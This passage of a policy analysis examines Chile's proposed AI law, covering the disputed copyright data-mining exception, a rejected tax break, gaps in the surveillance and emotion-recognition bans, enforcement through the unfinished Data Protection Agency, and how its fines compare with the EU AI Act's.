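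The Boric government also argued that rules can attract business. Aguayo told the CCS meeting that the bill would encourage innovation and give companies legal certainty. According to T13, the Kast government instead expects a lighter model to bring investment. Neither side seems to have offered investment data. The certainty argument is reasonable in principle, since a company can plan around a rule it understands, but it only weakly supports the 2024 bill, which still lacked its list of high-risk systems. Amunátegui and colleagues warn that unresolved bills also create legal uncertainty.

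### The copyright exception

The most heated dispute over money concerned artists. Article 31 of the 2024 bill would have added an exception to the copyright law, allowing anyone to copy, adapt, distribute or communicate a lawfully published work without permission or payment. The use had to be exclusively for the statistical analysis of large numbers of works or large volumes of data, and it could not be a "covert exploitation" of the works. The government said the exception would modernise the law for the kind of data mining involved in AI training.

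The Unión Nacional de Artistas (UNA), which brings together artists' guilds, unions and rights-management societies, opposed the article. In *Proyecto de Ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"*, its executive director, Torres, pointed out that eleven ministers had signed the bill but the culture minister had not. He also argued that the bill regulates the output of AI systems but leaves their inputs unregulated, and that an industry worth about 150 billion dollars in 2023 would get its raw material for free.

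Torres's best argument is that the bill defines neither "statistical analysis" nor "covert exploitation". He therefore expected companies to present commercial uses as analysis and thought nobody could police the difference. The article also covers distribution and communication to the public, which training a model does not normally require.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He cites Napster and Sci-Hub as warnings about data mining, but both became notorious for giving people access to whole works. He also says that Chile has no AI development, although CENIA has led work on Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America. Finally, he says that both Europe and Britain let rights holders reserve their works. The EU does, since companies there may mine works for commercial purposes unless the owner objects, but British law instead limits its exception to non-commercial research. The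 Chilean exception was broader than the European ones it was modelled on.

There is a good case for some exception. A university or startup cannot negotiate with the owners of millions of texts, while a large foreign company can buy licences or train its models in a country that allows training on protected works, as Japan has since 2019. Because copyright is territorial, refusing an exception in Chile may hardly affect companies that train their models abroad and will mostly restrict local developers. This weakens Torres's claim that the exception would mainly serve the international industry, but not his demand for compensation.

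SCD, the society that collects royalties for Chilean musicians, also objected. The government then narrowed the exception to research and non-profit use. This appeared to exclude the commercial developers who worried UNA most, although a company might still have sold a model that a non-profit had trained. The committee unanimously rejected the exception.

Deputies moved in the opposite direction. Under the version that reached the Senate, the use of an AI system is an "incident" if it results in a violation of copyright or related rights. The effect of this is unclear, because that version seems to have dropped the title on serious incidents.

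### The return of the exception and the proposed tax break

The Kast government revived the copyright question in a different bill, its broad tax and reconstruction reform. On 8 July 2026, El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported that finance minister Jorge Quiroz had promised a third version of the article on AI and intellectual property. There were serious doubts in the Senate's finance committee about whether the article belonged in the reform. Valdenegro's *Hacienda formaliza baja del impuesto corporativo a 22% en ley miscelánea* (2026) reported that the ministry filed its final amendments the next evening without the article.

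Olmos and Rivera report that the December substitute does not settle the matter either. Until Congress decides, anyone who trains a model on protected works in Chile must get permission or rely on exceptions that lawmakers wrote for other purposes, such as quotation and teaching.

The disputed tax break in Lincolao's draft was 100% accelerated depreciation. Cooperativa reported that the objection was its cost to public funds. The finance ministry's team had rejected the tax break by 12 November, according to Ex-Ante's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026).

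Accelerated depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit sooner. A firm that buys servers for 100 million pesos, deducts the cost evenly over five years and pays tax at 22% saves 4.4 million pesos a year. If it can deduct the full cost in the first year, it saves 22 million that year and nothing afterwards. The total saving is the same, but the state collects the tax later, and the shortfall in revenue in the first years grows with the amount invested.

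The finance ministry's objection is therefore understandable, especially as it was cutting the corporate tax rate at the same time. The benefit would also do little for the small companies at the centre of the debate about compliance costs. A startup that rents its computing power and makes a loss has almost nothing to depreciate and no tax to save, while a data centre operator with large profits and expensive hardware would gain a lot.

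## Fundamental rights and the capacity to enforce them

The 2024 bill refers to fundamental rights throughout, but it sets fines for breaking only some of the rules that protect them. Article 4 requires operators to avoid discriminatory effects, comply with privacy law and promote gender equality. For high-risk systems, article 7 adds a duty to try to respect the rights of the people affected and a duty to prevent stereotypes. Article 24, which lists the infractions, mentions neither article. If a low-risk system discriminated, the company using it would break article 4 without risking a fine under the bill, although the anti-discrimination law would still apply.

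Protection therefore depends mainly on the bans in article 6 and the high-risk requirements in article 8. The bill also defines profiling (roughly, the automated evaluation of someone's work, health, finances or behaviour) but does not use the term elsewhere.

### Where the bans stop

The ban on subliminal manipulation applies only if a system leads people to do something that damages their physical or mental health. A shop that used hidden techniques to make customers overspend would probably escape it. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers other kinds of harm, but it would apply only if the shop took advantage of something like its customers' age, poverty or personality.

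Social scoring is a harder case for the state, because the ban names socio-economic level as one possible basis for a score. Chile already ranks households by socio-economic level in its Registro Social de Hogares, which public bodies use to decide who receives benefits. If an AI system did the ranking, a family that lost a subsidy could argue that its score had led to harmful treatment. The ban's wording does not rule out this argument, though a court would be very unlikely to accept it because much of Chile's social policy depends on such rankings.

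The bill's ban on inferring emotions has no exceptions, even for police. The EU AI Act allows the practice at work and in schools for medical or safety reasons, so software that detects panic in a crane operator could be legal in Spain and illegal in Chile.

The bans and the fines also cover different acts. Article 5 prohibits putting a banned system on the market or into service, whereas article 24 sets fines for those who put it into service or use it. A firm that sells such a system to a distributor may therefore break the law without committing a listed infraction.

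Amunátegui and colleagues were surprised that the bill does not prohibit tampering with the data used to develop AI systems, which they consider particularly serious. Chile's 2022 law on computer crime may cover some cases.

### Police, defence and public cameras

The bill makes an exception that lets security and prosecution bodies use real-time biometric identification in public. It covers "crímenes o simples delitos", which in Chilean law means every criminal offence except the most minor ones, so police could scan a crowd for a pickpocket as well as a murderer. It also covers threats to public security, which the bill does not define.

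The EU AI Act lets police use such systems only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve the use first. The Chilean article requires no such approval and sets no limits on place or duration.

Its closing words, "in accordance with the law", might supply some of these limits. Chile's code of criminal procedure requires a judge's prior authorisation for investigative measures that restrict constitutional rights, and a defence lawyer could argue that scanning faces is such a measure. The argument is weaker if the police are watching a square to prevent crime and have not opened an investigation. It is also unclear whether a municipality that runs street cameras counts as a security body.

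Some kinds of surveillance fall outside the ban altogether:

- Searching recorded video later, because the ban covers only identification without significant delay. This applies to shopping centres as well as to police.
- Identifying people by their voices, because the ban covers only video.
- Comparing faces with the Civil Registry's identity photos, because the ban on building face databases covers only images from the internet and closed-circuit television. Real-time use by a private company would still be illegal.

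The police also do not always have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Article 12 exempts AI systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report offences.

The list of exempt defence systems would be confidential, so a person misidentified by a military system might never learn whether the law applied. Chile's armed forces also help guard the northern border, and the bill does not specify what happens if they use a listed system for this work.

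### From a wrong decision to compensation

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Temuco loses a housing subsidy because software that the ministry bought from a private supplier wrongly marks her application as fraudulent. In this case, the 2024 bill is in force and the list of high-risk systems includes the software.

An applicant rejected by a ministry would first have to find out that software was involved. The transparency requirement in article 8 does not clearly oblige the ministry to mention the software in its rejection letter, and article 4 requires an explanation of results only "when appropriate". In the 2024 hearings, both the Transparency Council and Carlos Amunátegui said the rules on transparency and explainability were insufficient and would therefore be hard to apply. But the Council also feared unnecessary restrictions on systems that people already use.

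If she did find out, she could complain to the Data Protection Agency or report the violation of her rights as a serious incident, which the Agency would pass on to the operator. But article 13 does not oblige the operator itself to report incidents to the Agency, and article 24 sets no fine for missing the 72-hour deadline for notifying the people affected.

Experts in Roberts's 2024 consultation for the Library of Congress found the incident mechanism inadequate. Amunátegui and colleagues report that these experts asked for explicit criteria at certain stages and more open procedures. Roberts recommended more audits and direct reports to the Agency before anyone complains. The Chamber seems to have done the opposite by dropping the title on incidents.

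The Agency could then demand information from the ministry and the supplier and summon their staff. If it brought charges, the accused operator would have 15 working days to respond, and the whole procedure could last at most six months. The bill does not expressly let the Agency test the software or order the ministry to switch it off. It also does not give the woman a right to be heard after she complains.

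A fine would not help her directly. If the Agency fined the ministry, public money would only move from one account to another. The new data protection law, Law 21.719, deals with this by fining the head of the public body a share of their salary, but the AI bill has no such rule.

Either side could challenge the result. Article 27 allows anyone harmed by an unlawful final decision of the Agency to go to a court of appeals within 15 days, and then to the Supreme Court. The woman could presumably use this route if the Agency dismissed her complaint. This new work for the courts helps explain why the Chamber had to consult the Supreme Court about the bill.

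She would need a separate civil claim to get compensation. Article 29 provides a faster procedure than an ordinary lawsuit, and the judge could also order the ministry to stop the harmful conduct. But she would have to prove that the software caused her loss, and the ministry could argue that an official would have rejected her too. The evidence would be in logs that the ministry or the supplier holds, and the bill gives her no right to see them.

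Where an operator has broken its record-keeping duties, Amunátegui and colleagues would also let a court accept probabilistic causation. If officials wrongly reject 2 in 100 honest applicants and the software wrongly rejects 8, including those 2, then 6 of the 8 would have received the subsidy without the software. The chance that the software caused a wrongly rejected applicant's loss is therefore 75%. This would help the applicant considerably, but the ordinary rule on causation would still apply to an operator with perfect records and poor software.

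### The size of the fines

The bill sets its fines in UTM, a tax unit that follows inflation. The maximum amounts below use the rates published alongside BioBioChile's *Ley de Protección de Datos vuelve a aplazar su entrada en vigencia* (2026) on 17 November, which were 72,440 pesos per UTM and 1,001 pesos per dollar.

| Infraction | Chile's bill of May 2024 | In pesos | In dollars | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
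| Using a banned system | 20,000 UTM | 1,449 million | 1.45 million | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking the high-risk rules | 10,000 UTM | 724 million | 0.72 million | €15 million or 3% |
| Not disclosing that a system is a machine | 5,000 UTM | 362 million | 0.36 million | €15 million or 3% |

For a large company, the higher of the two EU figures applies. Even the fixed amount of €35 million is about 27 times Chile's maximum. A multinational with sales of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million in the EU and €1.3 million in Chile. It might treat the Chilean fine as a business expense.

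For small companies the comparison is reversed, because the EU applies the lower figure to them. A Chilean firm at the upper limit of the "smaller company" category, with annual sales of about 4.1 billion pesos, could in theory owe 35% of its sales, compared with a maximum of 7% under the EU rule. The real fine would probably be much lower, because Article 25 requires the Agency to consider a company's size. Still, a percentage limit would protect small firms better and deter large ones more. Law 21.719 has the same three fixed ceilings and adds a percentage of sales for larger companies that repeat an offence, but the AI bill has no such percentage.

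### Audits before the state allocates benefits

The woman in Temuco would benefit most from a check before the ministry used the software. Amunátegui and colleagues propose this check for every public body that uses AI to determine rights or allocate social or environmental benefits. The body would have to examine and register its system, and an audit report would have to show that the system had passed tests and met minimum technical standards. The body would keep these documents so that anyone interested could request them under the transparency rules.

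This is stricter than anything the paper proposes for companies. The paper's reason is that holding the state responsible afterwards is harder than suing a private firm. This is a good argument, and citizens also cannot get housing subsidies elsewhere. However, the proposal does not specify who would carry out the audits or whether a public body would need a new audit after each update. It also focuses on benefits, so police cameras would need a separate rule.

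According to the paper, nobody knows which mechanisms the state currently uses. This is a little too strong, since GobLab, a research group at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, maintains a public catalogue of government algorithms, though a voluntary catalogue can easily miss systems. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia described a December 2023 circular on responsible AI use as a way to get a preliminary measure of how widely public bodies use these tools, which suggests that the government did not have complete information either.

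Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation that began in Chile and works across Latin America, published a study by Matías Valderrama in 2021, three years before the bill. It examined Alerta Niñez, a government system that scored children by their estimated risk of having their rights violated. One concern was that state records contain more information about poorer families, which could raise their scores. An audit could look for this kind of bias, so the study supports the case for audits, but it does not assess the bill's articles.

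### An agency without a board

The Boric government chose the Data Protection Agency as the enforcer because, in its view, every AI system relies on data. This makes sense for face databases and profiling but is less convincing for a robot whose safety component fails, because the Agency would then need engineers as well as privacy lawyers.

Another objection in the hearings, where Rodrigo Durán of CENIA was among the critics, was that the Agency would receive broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. The bill's last transitory article supports this objection. It charges the first year's costs to the science ministry, with the Treasury covering any shortfall, and sets aside no specific amount for the Agency.

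Durán also criticised the composition of the technical advisory council. Nine of its sixteen seats were for public officials, including the science minister as chair, and nine members were a quorum. The officials could therefore have adopted the proposed list of high-risk systems without any academic, company or civil society group present. The ministries of defence and foreign affairs had seats, but those of health and labour did not. The Chamber abolished this poorly designed council, but doing so also removed the only seats guaranteed to civil society.

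The experts Roberts consulted thought that the conditions for supervising the banned uses did not exist, and they questioned whether the regulator would have the staff and technical skills to identify and track high-risk systems. Amunátegui and colleagues do not say how many experts there were or how Roberts chose them, so the consultation is more useful as a list of problems than as a measure of expert opinion.

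These doubts have since become more pressing. Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Marusic (2026) reported in August, in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, that the Agency should have been operating by 1 June but still did not exist, and that associations of large companies were asking for a delay.

The Kast government then proposed to postpone the law by a year. Marcelo Drago, who heads an association of data protection professionals, blamed the delay mainly on the state's own lack of preparation. In Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), he said the government should have sent the Senate new nominees for the Agency's board, and that any delay should last six months at most. He also thought the postponement favored companies that had not prepared over those that had. This complaint is fair, but a law without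 its regulator would also have been hard on the companies that had prepared.

According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the proposal also enlarged the board from three members to five. The president appoints them with the approval of two-thirds of the senators in office, so the government needs many votes from outside its own coalition. Former senator Felipe Harboe suggested applying the law in stages while keeping its substantive rules in force.

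24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported on 18 November that Congress had settled on a shorter delay, to 15 October 2027. The Agency was still not in place. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described the postponement as ready to become law and said it provides for the board's early appointment. Two days later, the El Mostrador column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the government uses them to appoint the board, set up the Agency and publish guidance on time.

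The delay strengthens Álvarez and Mena's view that Chile should put its data law into practice before regulating AI. If the 2024 bill had passed quickly, it would have given an enforcement role to a body with no board or inspectors. But the delay also shows a disadvantage of waiting, because until October 2027 people have to rely on the 1999 data law, which has no specialised regulator. They cannot yet use the new law's rights against automated decisions, rights that a rejected job applicant would need under the UC proposal.

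### If penalties move to sector laws

The UC report proposes removing the bill's infractions and fines, and the government's December substitute leaves penalties to other laws. A person harmed by AI would then complain to whichever authority supervises the activity. For example, a bank customer would go to the financial regulator and an employee to the labour inspectorate.

These authorities have the advantage of knowing their fields and already existing, while the Data Protection Agency does not yet exist. The woman in Temuco could ask the Comptroller General, who reviews the legality of public bodies' actions, to examine her case without waiting for a new institution. However, labour inspectors have apparently not used their power over platform algorithms, which suggests that legal powers alone are not enough.

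The size of the fines would also vary. The general maximum for breaking consumer law is 300 UTM, or about 22 million pesos, and only a court can impose it. That is less than a sixtieth of the top fine in the 2024 bill, although consumer law sets higher fines for some offences and allows collective claims.

The biggest change would affect the bans. A sector authority can punish only what its own law prohibits, and no sector law clearly prohibits a school from inferring its pupils' emotions or a shopping centre from identifying visitors in real time. Both cases involve biometric data, so the data protection law would probably restrict them, but the Agency that enforces it has not opened yet. Álvarez and Mena warned that a framework of ethical principles might remain declarations without practical effect. To avoid this, Congress would have to choose which bans to keep and write each one, with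 a penalty, into a law that an existing authority enforces.
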